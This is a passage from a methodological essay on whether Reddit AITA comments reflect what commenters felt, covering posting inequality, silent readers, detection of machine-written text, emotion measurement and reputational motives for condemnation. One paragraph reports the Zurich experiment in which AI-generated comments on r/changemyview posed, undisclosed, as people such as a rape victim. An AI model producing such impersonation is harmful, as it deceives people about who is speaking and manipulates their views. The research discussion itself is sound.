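Neither end of the table is a reliable count of abusive people. Kumar and colleagues tested the tool on comments that human raters had already scored. At the 0.9 threshold, about three quarters of the comments it flagged were toxic, but their accuracy figures imply that it caught only about one in a hundred of the comments that raters found at least moderately toxic. Lower thresholds catch more toxic comments but also flag more that aren't toxic. When the researchers hand-checked comments from accounts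 that had never scored above 0.9, only 19 percent of those selected at the 0.5 threshold were toxic. *Assessing the toxicity of Reddit comments*, published in PeerJ, uses its own definition and reports that 13 percent of users had posted toxic comments.

Part of the link between toxicity and volume also arises because a test that requires only one toxic comment picks out people who write a lot, even if their comments are no more toxic than anyone else's. If every comment had a one in 1,000 chance of crossing the threshold, an account with ten comments would have a 1 percent chance of joining the toxic group, and an account with 1,000 comments would have a 63 percent chance.

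A small group can write a third of a site's comments, though the exact share may differ on AITA. Kumar and colleagues excluded comments longer than 300 characters because toxicity tools handle long texts poorly, and comments by the AITA users in Hou and colleagues' study averaged slightly longer than that. The Reddit-wide figures therefore leave out many of the comments in which people explain their verdicts.

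Heavy writers distort a moral dataset only if they judge differently from everyone else. Suppose that the 3.1 percent condemn some act at a rate of 60 percent and the other accounts at a rate of 30 percent. Both rates are invented. Let *a* be the heavy writers' share of people and *c* their share of comments, and let *h* and *o* be the condemnation rates of the heavy writers and the others:

*Rate per comment = ch + (1 − c)o = 0.333 × 0.6 + 0.667 × 0.3 ≈ 40 percent*

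*Rate per person = ah + (1 − a)o = 0.031 × 0.6 + 0.969 × 0.3 ≈ 31 percent*

The gap between the two rates equals (*c* − *a*)(*h* − *o*). If heavy writers condemn at the same rate as the others, the gap is zero however much they write. If the two groups differ, a researcher can largely remove the distortion by weighting each author equally, because the data usually include usernames. The problem mostly affects work that pools many threads, since a commenter normally gives one verdict per AITA thread.

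### Readers who write nothing

Giving authors equal weight doesn't account for people who never write. In *The Tip of the Iceberg*, Oswald, Schulz and colleagues (2025) describe a gap, persistent across platforms and cultures, between the small minority who write most political content online and the majority who only read it. They warn, as Iyer explains in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (2025), that outspoken users can mislead observers about which way the majority leans and how varied its opinions are. Datasets of comments don't show the size of the gap because silent readers don't appear in them. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of comments on news articles, therefore treats its measures of inequality as lower bounds.

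Much of this research concerns politics. In polls that Rinehart helped run, 70 percent of respondents said they stay out of political conversations online. People may be more willing to judge a stranger's wedding dispute, so the figures for politics don't apply directly to AITA.

In *Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions with a Collective Field Experiment* (2025), Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen recruited 520 Americans to discuss 20 political issues in six private Reddit communities. The most prolific participants tended to be male and very interested in politics, according to a summary on idw, a German science news service. Payments drew more people in but only moderately reduced the inequality in participation, and appeals to norms had little effect, so the inequality seems hard to remove. The traits of heavy writers evidently depend on the forum, since women appear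 to write most of the comments on AITA.

There is also some direct evidence that the strength of a reaction affects whether people express it. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), a survey about unspoken opinions on Reddit, participants who agreed more strongly with a viewpoint said they were more likely to share it. When participants would not share a viewpoint under their main account, most said they would probably just read the discussion. The next most common choice was to talk to friends and family offline, as Carson did before he posted. Participants were predicting their own behaviour, but their answers suggest that comments overrepresent people with strong views.

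A simple formula gives the size of the distortion. Suppose 1,000 people read about Nina's broken promise and 300 of them condemn her. Suppose also that 30 percent of these 300 comment, compared with 10 percent of the other 700. These numbers are invented too. The thread then has 90 condemning comments and 70 others, so 56 percent of comments condemn Nina although only 30 percent of readers do. In general, if *q* is the share of readers who condemn and *k* is how many times as likely they are to comment as other readers, the share of comments that condemn is:

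*s = kq / (kq + 1 − q)*

With *q* at 0.3 and *k* at 3, this gives 0.9 / 1.6, or 56 percent. The formula uses only the ratio between the two rates of commenting, so the result is the same whether one reader in ten comments or one in 1,000. A thread with 10,000 comments can therefore be as misleading as one with 100.

A researcher sees *s* and wants *q*, so the formula is more useful in reverse:

*q = s / (s + k(1 − s))*

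In the thread described earlier, 80 of 100 commenters condemned Nina. If *k* is 1, 80 percent of readers condemned her too. If *k* is 3, 57 percent did, and if *k* is greater than 4, most readers sided with Nina. Comments can also understate condemnation, perhaps because people who disapprove of a stranger often prefer to say nothing. If they are half as likely to comment as other readers, 89 percent of readers condemned her.

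The thread doesn't reveal *k*, the ratio of the majority side's commenting rate to the other side's, and it may vary from post to post. But a researcher can work out how large *k* would have to be to overturn a conclusion. If *s* is the majority's share of commenters, most readers agree with that majority unless *k* exceeds *s* / (1 − *s*). When 80 percent of commenters are on one side, that limit is 4, and a *k* that large is plausible. At 95 percent the limit is 19, so very lopsided threads are safer evidence of what most readers thought, provided that the comments are sincere. A thread with 55 percent on one side is almost no evidence of what most readers thought, because a *k* of 1.3 would be enough to reverse the majority.

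### Text that records nobody's reaction

A poster may have made up the story, in which case nobody felt the guilt or hurt it describes. The comments can still be sincere, because commenters react to the act as described, much as participants in a laboratory react to an invented dilemma. Their reactions can therefore still serve as evidence under a response standard. Invented stories are a bigger problem for conclusions about posters' feelings or about which conflicts people have. Someone who invents a story to attract attention will probably choose worse behaviour than most people encounter. Researchers can't count invented posts from the text alone, because a plausible one looks just like a true story.

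Coordinated accounts affect the comments themselves. If one person runs 20 accounts, a count of authors includes that person 20 times. Kumar and colleagues did not try to identify such accounts, because the detection methods are immature and error-prone. They looked at who received toxic replies and found that in 8 percent of cases a cluster of accounts had attacked the same target at once. The attackers may all be real people who are sincerely angry, but if someone sent them to the thread, their anger is weak evidence of how its ordinary readers reacted.

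In the best-known case of machine-written comments on a forum of this kind, University of Zurich researchers spent months posting AI-generated comments on the debating forum r/changemyview, without telling users, to test how persuasive the comments were. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some posed as people with particular identities or experiences, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and knew about it only because the researchers had told them. Anyone who had collected the forum's text before then would have recorded first-person accounts of invented experiences, along with human replies that were probably sincere reactions to invented people.

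Other machine-written text is harder to count, but it seems to be a minority of what appears on Reddit, in line with Gilbert's estimate of around 5 percent. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) followed the site from January 2022 to July 2024 and found a rise after late 2022, though to a lower level than on Medium or Quora. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared 223,775 comments from 149 communities and found that machine-written comments fell by 5.7 percent in communities where people seek information, relative to other communities. This relative figure doesn't give a total for the site, and one of the study's two detectors could reliably recognize comments from only one language model, GPT-4o, which is now old.

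Deleting everything that a detector flags would also delete some human writing. The detector in the 2024 study wrongly flagged 1.7 percent of human text from Reddit. If 5 percent of a dataset were machine-written and the detector caught all of it, about a quarter of the flagged text would still be human. Filtering could also remove more writing from some groups of people than from others. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), a freely available detector flagged 1.9 percent of posts by users who were probably autistic and 1.5 percent of posts by other Reddit users. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may really have been machine-written. A filter could also remove a complaint by someone who was furious and asked a chatbot to tidy up the wording.

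### What an audit should record

Researchers can't correct most of these distortions afterwards, but they can record enough information for others to estimate them. They should report the number of distinct authors alongside the number of comments, the median number of comments per author, and the share of comments written by the most active 1 percent of authors. It also helps to calculate every verdict rate both per comment and per author. If the two rates are similar, unequal posting has not affected the result much.

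Even author counts measure accounts rather than people. *Posting Patterns of Members of Parental Subreddits* (2025) reports that 60 percent of users in 55 parenting forums had posted there only once, and that most of these users were active elsewhere on Reddit. The study could not track anyone who switched to a throwaway account for a sensitive topic, so a person with three throwaways would be counted as three users who rarely post.

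An audit should count deletions separately because there can be very many of them. Hou and colleagues started with 456,200 AITA posts after removing empty and deleted ones, yet they counted 721,504 users who had posted. The user count presumably includes people whose posts had disappeared. If so, more than a third of all posts were missing before the analysis began. The surviving threads will also make the forum look more forgiving than it was if posters tend to delete their stories after harsh verdicts. An audit should therefore separate deletions by authors from removals by moderators where the archive allows it, and note which rules and automatic filters were in force at the time.

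The dates of posts are easy to record and explain a lot. Kumar and colleagues saw toxic comments spike after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol, so an average over the 18 months they studied partly reflects those events. A forum's membership also changes over time. Gottfried reports in *About a Third of Americans Have Left an Online Community* (2026) that about a third of American adults have left an online community, most often because they lost interest, and that younger adults are more likely to leave. A researcher who wants to avoid machine-written text might use only posts from before late 2022, but those posts would come only from people who were on the forum then.

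An audit should also report the number of views, if the platform provides it. View counts would show roughly how many readers stayed silent but not what they felt, so a researcher who needs *k* would still have to ask them.

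## Checking whether written words show what the writer felt

People who comment may not feel what their comments suggest. To check this, researchers need both a person's writing and that person's own report of how they felt. Several studies have collected both, often by experience sampling, which means asking people several times a day how they feel. Most of these studies concern mood and everyday emotions rather than moral reactions. Their results depend heavily on how the researchers infer emotions from the text, and on whether they are inferring the emotions of one person or a whole community.

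### Counting emotion words

The easiest way to analyze a large amount of text is to count words. Many psychologists use a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which calculates what percentage of a text's words appear on lists such as "positive emotion" or "anger".

Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...?*, combined four experience-sampling studies of young adults who used Facebook. The emotion words in people's posts didn't predict the feelings they reported, or vice versa. When the researchers simulated much larger samples, statistically significant relationships appeared, but in three of six models they were in the wrong direction, so more data would have made a researcher more confident of a false conclusion. Human judges' ratings of how emotional the same posts were did predict how the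 writers felt, so the posts contained information about feelings that the word counts missed.

Earlier work on 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the emotion words in their posts and their scores on a standard questionnaire on positive and negative emotion. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) The questionnaire measured general emotional tendencies, which a few weeks of posts might not reveal.

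The same problem appears in speech. For *The Language of Well-Being*, 185 students wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes, and reported their emotions four times a day. LIWC's emotion scores for the transcripts had no significant relationship with the students' reports. The number of words a student spoke was a better guide to positive emotion than the share of positive words. Research assistants who listened to the recordings did better than LIWC, and their ratings had a standardized association with the students' own of 0.37 for positive emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion. But the assistants could hear tone of voice, so this doesn't show that anyone could have judged the students' emotions from the transcripts alone.

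Word counts fail partly because they ignore context. "Great" is counted as a positive word even in "a great disaster". *The Language of Well-Being* describes a check in which people looked at 1,000 uses of LIWC's emotion words and judged that about 30 percent did not carry the intended emotion. On AITA, a program that treated "asshole" as an angry word would also find anger in every comment that says "you're not the asshole". It would find none in "She was counting on you, and you knew that", even if the writer was furious.

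### When writers rate their own posts

Writers are in the best position to judge the emotion in their own posts. For *Emotion in Social Media* (Panger, 2017), 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users reported their feelings for a week and rated the emotional content of their recent posts. Their ratings correlated with their reported feelings at 0.44 on Facebook and 0.47 on Twitter. When Panger replaced the writers' ratings with LIWC scores, the correlations fell to 0.09 and 0.06, and neither was statistically significant.

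These correlations are for how positive or negative people felt overall. The correlations for anger were much lower. After Panger adjusted for some people's habit of choosing high or low numbers for everything, they were 0.16 on Facebook and 0.18 on Twitter, compared with 0.62 for loneliness on both. Shame also had one of the lowest correlations. Posts contained more anger than people reported in their daily lives, so a researcher who took posts as a sample of someone's week would overestimate the person's anger.

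The angry posts may still have been sincere. Panger compared people's posts with their feelings across several days, and anger can be brief. Someone who is furious for ten minutes, posts about it and then has a pleasant week would weaken the correlation even if every word was honest. A researcher who wants to know whether a comment expressed real anger needs to compare it with what the writer felt when they wrote it.

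Panger also found that Facebook posts were a worse guide to negative feelings for people who adapted their behaviour to what others expected, and for people who worried about what they posted. On Twitter, most measures of concern about self-presentation made no clear difference, but posts were a better guide to negative feelings for people who were more depressed, neurotic or introverted. Researchers therefore can't assume that a method that works on one platform will work on another, or that it will work equally well for all of a platform's users.

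### Anger that readers miss

Anyone studying AITA has to rely on readers to judge what commenters felt, because the commenters haven't rated their own comments. *WRIME* (Kajiwara, Chu and colleagues, 2021) tested how well readers can recognize a writer's emotions. The researchers paid 50 Japanese social media users to rate the emotions behind 17,000 of their own posts on a scale from 0 to 3, and paid three other people to rate the same posts as readers.

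When writers reported strong anger, readers marked no anger in 58.6 percent of cases. In one post, the writer had found a flat tyre and heard that someone might have flattened it on purpose. The writer reported the highest level of both sadness and anger. All three readers marked sadness, but two marked no anger and the third marked only a little. Of the published examples, this is about the closest to a moral case, because the writer suspected that someone had wronged them.

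Readers missed anger much more often than they saw anger the writer had not reported. The published figures imply that readers noticed only about 22 percent of the cases in which writers reported any anger. When readers did mark anger, the writer had reported some in roughly three cases out of four. Anger that readers saw was therefore fairly good evidence that the writer felt it, but calm wording was weak evidence that the writer was calm. If the same holds on AITA, a researcher who looked for angry comments would find mostly people who were angry, but would miss many other angry people.

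Adding readers would not have helped much, because the three readers tended to miss the same things. They agreed with one another about anger fairly well, with scores between 0.58 and 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their scores against the writers were only 0.36 to 0.39. A researcher who saw only how well the readers agreed with one another could therefore place too much confidence in their ratings.

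The study somewhat exaggerates the gap. Kajiwara and colleagues asked readers to mark the emotions they received from a post, and a reader could understand that a stranger is angry about a tyre without receiving any anger. Some of the posts were also years old, so writers may have reported the emotions they remembered or those they felt on rereading.

Nakagawa, Kitada and Iyatomi (2022), in *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents*, used an enlarged version of the same collection, with 43,200 posts, to study what they call hidden anger. Writers rated anger at 2 or higher 3,040 times, while the readers' average reached 2 only 543 times. Averages reach high values less often than single ratings do, so this comparison also overstates the difference. In the original collection, writers rated anger at 2 or higher 1,308 times, and each reader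 did so between 466 and 566 times.

The examples show why the anger was hard to see. One writer ordered a hamburger at McDonald's, heard that there weren't any, and bought a cheeseburger while thinking that this couldn't be true. The writer rated the anger at 2, and all three readers rated it at 0. Another had stayed up late playing despite having work the next day, and reported the same level of anger, presumably at themselves. Once someone points out the anger, a reader can often see the reason for it. Readers hardly ever saw much more anger than the writer reported.

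### Language models as readers

Language models can use context that word lists ignore, so they might be better at identifying what a writer felt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 American social media users to submit their own posts, 729 in total, and to choose which of 27 emotions each one expressed. Other people and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled the posts from screenshots.

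The models beat the human readers on most emotions. On a measure that combines missed emotions with false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.40. Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the author scored 0.32, and less similar readers scored 0.28. The models scored higher because they missed fewer emotions. On average across the emotions, they found half of what the authors had reported, while the human groups found less than 30 percent. But only about 38 percent of the models' labels matched the author's, about the same share as for the human readers.

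Many of the posts that everyone misread came from Reddit discussions, where a comment can be hard to understand out of context. An AITA researcher can avoid some of this problem by giving the model the whole thread. Li and colleagues also found many posts that seemed emotional but that their writers had marked "neutral". This suggests that strong language doesn't prove strong feeling, but the evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers asked writers what their posts expressed, and some may have answered carelessly.

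These models are now old, and current ones are probably better at detecting emotion in text, but they still can't recover a feeling that left no trace there. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives of Adolescents*, studied a more favourable case, because the writers had no online audience to impress. Over several weeks, 97 adolescents repeatedly wrote texts and rated their emotions in the same surveys. The researchers predicted the ratings from the texts, using word lists, topics and scores from a GPT model.

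Across the whole group, predictions from the adolescents' text explained between 11 and 38 percent of the variation in negative emotions. When the researchers tested each adolescent separately, the average fell to between 6 and 11 percent. It is easier to tell which teenagers are generally unhappy than to tell when a particular teenager is having a bad afternoon. For overall negative feeling, the text explained none of the variation in some adolescents and 41 percent in others.

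Within-person results matter most to a researcher who, following Prinz, wants to know what a particular commenter is disposed to feel. The researcher needs to know whether the commenter gets angrier about broken promises than about other things, which is hard to tell if the commenter always writes angrily. Predictions of anger from the text generally matched reported anger better than reported sadness or nervousness, so the text carried some information about which negative emotion a person felt.

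Other studies report far better results for language models, but they measure agreement with human readers rather than with writers' own reports of what they felt. In *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, ChatGPT's ratings of how positive or negative people's writing was correlated at 0.96 with human ratings. *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* reports that GPT models detected emotions much more accurately than word lists, measured against labels that people had assigned by hand. Both results show that a model can replace human readers. If human readers overlook most of the anger that writers report, a model that imitated them perfectly would overlook it too.

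How positively people write can differ from the mood they report. In *GenAI-DBT* (November 2026), a small pilot trial, people who practised mindfulness with a specialized AI system came to write more positively than people who used a general chatbot, but the moods the two groups reported did not differ significantly. A pilot trial can easily miss a real difference in mood. Still, a researcher who measured only the text would have reported an emotional benefit that the participants' own ratings did not establish.

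### Whole communities are easier to read

Researchers have had much more success with averages over thousands of people. For *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022) worked with the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*. For 20 days in November 2020, a survey below every article asked readers whether their mood the previous day had been good or bad. The researchers compared the daily share of good moods among the 268,128 answers with the tone of 452,013 posts in the newspaper's discussion forum. They measured tone with both a word list and a trained language model.

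Over 20 days, the emotion expressed in forum posts had a correlation of 0.93 with the emotion people reported in a survey. For tweets by Austrians, the correlation was 0.63. Many of the survey respondents had probably never posted, so the forum posts seem to have tracked the mood of silent readers too. But 20 days is a short period, and the study averaged the text over three-day windows, so neighbouring days shared much of their data. The survey was also anonymous, so nobody could check whether any particular poster felt the way their posts sounded.

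Garcia, Pellert and colleagues (2021), in *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large*, found a similar pattern over two years. They compared more than 1.5 billion British tweets with a weekly representative survey of about 2,000 people. For sadness, a simple word count had a correlation of about 0.7 with the survey, both in data the researchers had already seen and in a later period for which they had preregistered predictions. The correlation for fear was high at first but fell to 0.47 in the later period. For positive words, it was only 0.30 and then 0.04, though it stayed above 0.5 when the researchers used a language model trained to detect joy. Averaging many tweets can't create a signal, so where the correlations are high, the tweets must contain at least a weak one.

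### How averages can succeed where individual readings fail

In this invented example, four people comment on Nina's broken promise, and a researcher uses their comments to estimate how angry each person is on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Commenter | Anger felt | Anger read from the comment | The same, if everyone writes 2 points angrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 10 |
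| D | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the third column, every reading is wrong by 2 points. The correlation between felt anger and the readings is 0.45, about what Panger found when writers rated their own posts. The readings for B and C are far apart, although the two felt almost the same. The average is still exactly right because the two overestimates cancel the two underestimates.

In general, each reading is the sum of three parts:

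*text score = felt anger + shared bias + individual error*

If the individual errors are independent and average zero, their effect on the average shrinks as the researcher adds people. If the typical error for one person is *σ*, the typical error in an average of *n* people is *σ*/√*n*. With a *σ* of 2, that is 1 point for four people and 0.02 points for 10,000. Adding people doesn't reduce the shared bias. In the last column, everyone exaggerates by 2 points, perhaps because the forum rewards harsh language, so the average is 2 points too high however many people comment.

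A correlation can't reveal this bias, and the one in the last column is still 0.45. If everyone felt 1 point angrier the next day, the average reading would rise from 7 to 8 as the true average rose from 5 to 6. Over 20 such days, the text could track people's feelings almost perfectly while overstating them every day. The Austrian result is compatible with such a bias because it shows that mood and text rose and fell together.

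Posts on real platforms share biases. Panger found that Facebook posts were more positive than their writers' daily lives, while tweets were more negative. In the original Japanese collection, writers reported some anger in about 15 percent of posts, but readers saw it in only about 5 percent. Collecting more posts of the same kind would not close that gap. Misreadings can also be shared, as when a program takes a sarcastic phrase literally every time someone uses it.

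Averaging may not be the only reason that written words can track the mood of whole communities. Garcia and colleagues found that tweets with sadness words were 75 percent more likely than other tweets to mention a third person. Some users may have been describing how the people around them felt. Such a tweet helps to measure the country's mood even if its writer was cheerful, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know the writer's own reaction.

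Pellert and Garcia compared one day or week with another, whereas researchers who study moral text such as AITA usually want to compare acts, for instance whether people are angrier about infidelity than about broken promises. A bias is harmless to that comparison only if it is the same for both acts. If forum users use harsher words about cheating than about other things that anger them equally, a ranking based on their comments will place cheating too high, and collecting more comments won't correct it.

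### From mood to moral disapproval

None of these studies asked people how strongly they disapproved of someone's conduct while they were judging it. Mood is a poor substitute because it describes how a person is doing in general, while a moral reaction is directed at an act. A commenter can be angry with Nina for two minutes and then report an excellent mood, which would wrongly suggest that the anger in the comment wasn't felt. Another can type YTA without caring about Nina and report a bad mood because of work, and a researcher could mistake that mood for evidence of real disapproval.

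Reports of anger come closer, but people get angry about many things that aren't wrongs. One writer in the Japanese collection reported strong anger about having to pull weeds and run a morning marathon. Even a perfect measure of anger would have to be combined with evidence of what the anger was about. Such a measure would also miss disapproval that people feel as disgust or disappointment, and the calm judgments that Smith explained by conditional sympathy.

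A more direct test would be to ask AITA commenters, when they give a verdict, how angry they feel, at whom, and whether they think the anger is justified. Researchers have used experience sampling to study moral events in daily life, but those include offline events. The timing of the questions would matter, because someone who has just typed YTA may claim to be angry to seem consistent, while someone who has just reported being calm may write a milder comment. Researchers could question a random half of the commenters before they write and the other half afterwards, and see whether the answers or the comments differ between the two groups.

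## Allowing for audiences and anonymity

Online writers nearly always have an audience and are often anonymous. Both facts can change what they write, and an audience can also change what they feel. For example, a commenter who condemns Nina for abandoning Tom on moving day also makes herself look like a good friend, which may be part of why she writes.

### How condemning someone can pay

Third-party punishment means punishing someone for a wrong that did not affect the punisher. It is puzzling because punishing takes effort and invites retaliation, while most of the benefit goes to other people. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) argue that punishers gain a reputation for being trustworthy. People who see someone punish selfishness infer that the punisher won't be selfish toward them, and choose the punisher as a partner.

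The inference works only if trustworthy people tend to lose less by punishing. Jordan and colleagues give two reasons why they might. Leaders and institutions that reward people for cooperating may also reward them for deterring harm to others. Trustworthy people also attract more partners, who can protect them from retaliation.

In an invented example, 50 of 100 people are trustworthy and 50 are exploitative. An observer gains 1 point from each trustworthy partner and loses 2 from each exploitative one. Punishing is easy enough to be worthwhile for 30 of the trustworthy people and 5 of the exploitative ones. If the observer accepts everyone, she loses 50 points. If she accepts only the 35 punishers, she gains 30 and loses 10, for a net gain of 20. It therefore makes sense for her to insist on punishers, and for people who can punish easily to do so.

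In general, let *t* and *e* be the chances that punishing is cheap for a trustworthy and an exploitative person. Let *b* be the share of trustworthy people times the gain from one, and *c* the share of exploitative people times the loss from one. Accepting punishers and rejecting everyone else pays when both of these hold:

*t / e > c / b*

*(1 − e) / (1 − t) > b / c*

In the example, *t/e* is 6 and *c/b* is 2, so the first condition holds. The second does too, because 2.25 is greater than 0.5.

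Jordan and colleagues tested the theory with an online game for real money. One player decided whether to share money with another, and an unaffected third player could pay to punish a refusal. A fourth player, who knew what the third had done, then decided how much money to entrust to the third. The researchers tripled this amount, and the third player chose how much to return. Fourth players entrusted 16 percentage points more of their money to punishers than to non-punishers. Punishers also returned 8 percentage points more, so the extra trust was justified.

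The researchers also ran a version in which the potential punishers could share money themselves. Sharing is clearer evidence of generosity, so the theory predicts that punishing will matter less when people can also share. The proportion who punished fell from 41 to 30 percent, punishers received only 4 points more trust than non-punishers, and they no longer returned more. Being able to punish did not have the same effect on sharing, which remained common and a strong signal.

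AITA resembles the version without sharing, because commenters can't carry Tom's boxes or pay his movers. They can offer sympathy or advice, but a verdict is probably the easiest way to show what sort of friend they would be. If the theory applies to forums, commenters will condemn Nina more often than they would if they could help Tom directly.

However, anyone can type YTA in a second. If condemning is equally easy for trustworthy and exploitative people, *t/e* is 1 and a condemnation gives observers no evidence of trustworthiness. A long, careful comment takes more effort and an unpopular verdict risks disapproval, so either could be a better signal.

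Even costly punishment is a rather ambiguous signal. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, people spent more on both punishing and helping when someone would observe them, but the increase was larger for helping. Observers also preferred helpers more strongly than they preferred punishers. Participants in *Severity over source* were more inclined to suspect a concern for reputation when an uninvolved person punished them than when the victim did.

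### Moral grandstanding

The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke call moral talk that aims at status "moral grandstanding". On their account, a grandstander wants others to think she is morally impressive and speaks in public partly to achieve this. She may still believe everything she says, and it may be true.

Tosi and Warmke describe typical forms of grandstanding that a researcher could look for in a thread. People "pile on" when they repeat a condemnation to show that they are on the right side. They "ramp up" when each tries to sound more morally serious than the last. If one commenter calls Nina thoughtless, the next calls her selfish and a third calls her toxic, they may be competing. But a sincere commenter who had just noticed that Tom couldn't afford the movers might also use a harsher word, so escalation alone doesn't prove grandstanding.

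Researchers have since tried to measure the motive with questionnaires. *Young men use moral outrage to claim status in political debates* (Petrova, 2026) reports on political scientist Sebastian Jungkunz's survey of 8,420 adults in Germany, France, Greece and Hungary. The survey distinguished a desire for prestige, or admiration from like-minded people, from a desire for dominance, which people satisfy by shaming opponents. Men aged 18 to 35 scored highest on dominance, largely regardless of the party they supported. The desire for prestige was common among both sexes and all age groups.

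These results suggest that prestige is the more likely motive on AITA, where women appear to write most of the comments. A commenter seeking prestige would want other regulars to find her fair and perceptive, and might choose the verdict she expects them to share.

A high score on the questionnaire doesn't show that someone is performing, because a person who cared only about justice could agree with one of its prestige items, "I want to be on the right side of history about moral/political issues." People may also be unaware that they want admiration, or reluctant to admit it.

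Research on online shaming finds mixed motives. *Why do People Engage in Online Shaming?*, a thesis from Flinders University, identifies four goals in earlier literature: punishing the wrongdoer, deterring others, gaining social acknowledgement and creating change. Only social acknowledgement is directly about the writer's own standing. A study summarized on the blog *Welcome to the Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care* found that people shame others both to do good and to feel good. Pleasure in the target's misfortune helped explain the link between people's concern for justice and their shaming. A commenter might therefore enjoy condemning Nina because they think Nina deserves it. If so, their pleasure would not be a sign that their disapproval was fake.

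Other writers give the audience a larger role. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) uses 110 million messages from the platform Parler to examine the theory that people post hate mainly to win praise from others and less to hurt the target. If the theory is right, insults are a poor guide to how strongly the writer feels about the person they insult. But the study says earlier tests gave only "some supporting evidence", and the theory concerns hatred of groups, which is very different from a dispute about moving house.

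### Sincere outrage can depend on reputation

In *Signaling when no one is watching*, Jordan and Rand (2019) studied moral outrage, which is anger or disgust at a perceived moral violation, combined with a wish to blame or punish. They argue that concern for reputation can influence how outraged people feel even when nobody will find out. This is a reason to doubt that condemnation performed for the sake of reputation can be separated from real condemnation.

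Jordan and Rand argue that people often respond as though someone were watching, because they usually do have a reputation to protect and checking for exceptions takes effort. Suppose you miss a charity collection at work because of a meeting, and on the way home you see a stranger insult a homeless person. They predict that you will be angrier than if you had been able to donate, because you have not yet shown anyone that you care.

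They tested this in seven anonymous experiments with 8,440 participants. Everyone rated their outrage at a player who refused to split 30 cents with another player, and some participants also had a chance to share money themselves. Nobody could gain a reputation, because the players were strangers who would not interact again. Participants without a chance to share still reported more outrage, averaging 35 out of 100 compared with 30 for the others.

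The difference is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Outrage varied much more with how generous people were. Among participants who could share, outrage averaged 38 for those who did and 13 for those who refused. Participants' outrage was thus a fairly good sign of their generosity, even though it also depended on something unrelated to the other player's conduct.

Some people who refused to share may have reported less outrage to avoid hypocrisy. Jordan and Rand invited participants from one experiment to another about two weeks later, to find out who would share when given the chance. They report some evidence that hypocrisy and sympathy for other selfish people don't fully explain the effect. Their theory about mental shortcuts has mixed support. When people had to pay to punish someone, the chance to share had a greater effect on those who were less deliberative, as the theory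 predicts, but this wasn't the case when people only rated their outrage.

If Jordan and Rand are right, reputation can be part of why someone is angry even if the person isn't thinking about it. Similarly, people feel hungry because their bodies need energy, but they aren't pretending to want food in order to get energy. A commenter may be truly furious with Nina, and may feel that way partly because people who show such anger tend to earn trust.

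A researcher therefore has to ask separately whether a commenter felt what she wrote and what caused the feeling. Prinz could count her anger whatever caused it, as long as it reflected a lasting disposition. Adam Smith's impartial spectator would discount any part of it that depended on whether she had recently had a chance to look generous.

### Choosing when to speak

An audience can also affect which feelings people express. Rotman, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Moral Outrage*, asked participants to choose tweets that they did or didn't find offensive, and that they thought their friends would or wouldn't. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to condemn each tweet on social media.

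| | Friends would be offended | Friends would not be offended |
|---|---|---|
| Participant is offended | 4.54 | 3.84 |
| Participant is not offended | 2.68 | 2.47 |

Participants' own offence made the larger difference, raising the ratings by 1.4 to 1.9 points. Expecting their friends to be offended added 0.7 points when participants were offended themselves, and only 0.2 when they were not. This is consistent with the idea that most people who condemn something are sincere, while others who feel the same keep quiet because they expect little support.

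In another experiment, run before the 2016 American election, 220 voters read an article that attributed insulting remarks about people on welfare to either Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. Among participants who could send only a private message to the candidate, willingness to complain did not clearly depend on party. When the message would be public, participants were more willing to condemn the candidate they opposed, although the difference for Clinton's supporters fell just short of statistical significance. Public political comments may therefore exaggerate how much people's disapproval depends on party. Both experiments measured what people said they would do, and some might never have posted anything.

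For an AITA thread, this can affect *k*, the ratio of the majority side's commenting rate to the other side's. Suppose most early comments condemn Nina. Readers who agree can expect support, while readers who side with Nina can expect arguments and downvotes. If some of Nina's supporters leave without commenting as a result, *k* rises and the thread becomes more lopsided, although nobody has changed their mind or written anything insincere.

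Support also affects how people respond to others' condemnations. Chen, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Audience Responses to Online Public Shaming in Online Environments*, had 742 people respond to tweets that shamed someone. Participants were more willing to like, share and comment on a tweet if they thought it was socially acceptable. An upvote on a harsh comment may partly reflect the voter's belief that such harshness is normal.

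### When other people's anger is catching

Readers may also become angrier because others are angry. Konishi, Oe and colleagues (2017) suggest an evolutionary reason in *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*. Someone who punishes a wrongdoer alone bears the whole burden and may become unpopular. If people's anger increases when others are angry too, they will tend to punish together.

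In the first study, 237 Japanese students read about violations such as downloading films illegally or wearing everyday clothes to a wedding. They felt more outrage at acts they thought more Japanese people would condemn. In the third study, 687 adults recalled a real wrong they had witnessed, and perceived condemnation correlated with outrage at 0.27. Neither result shows that other people's views caused the outrage, because angry people may assume that others agree with them.

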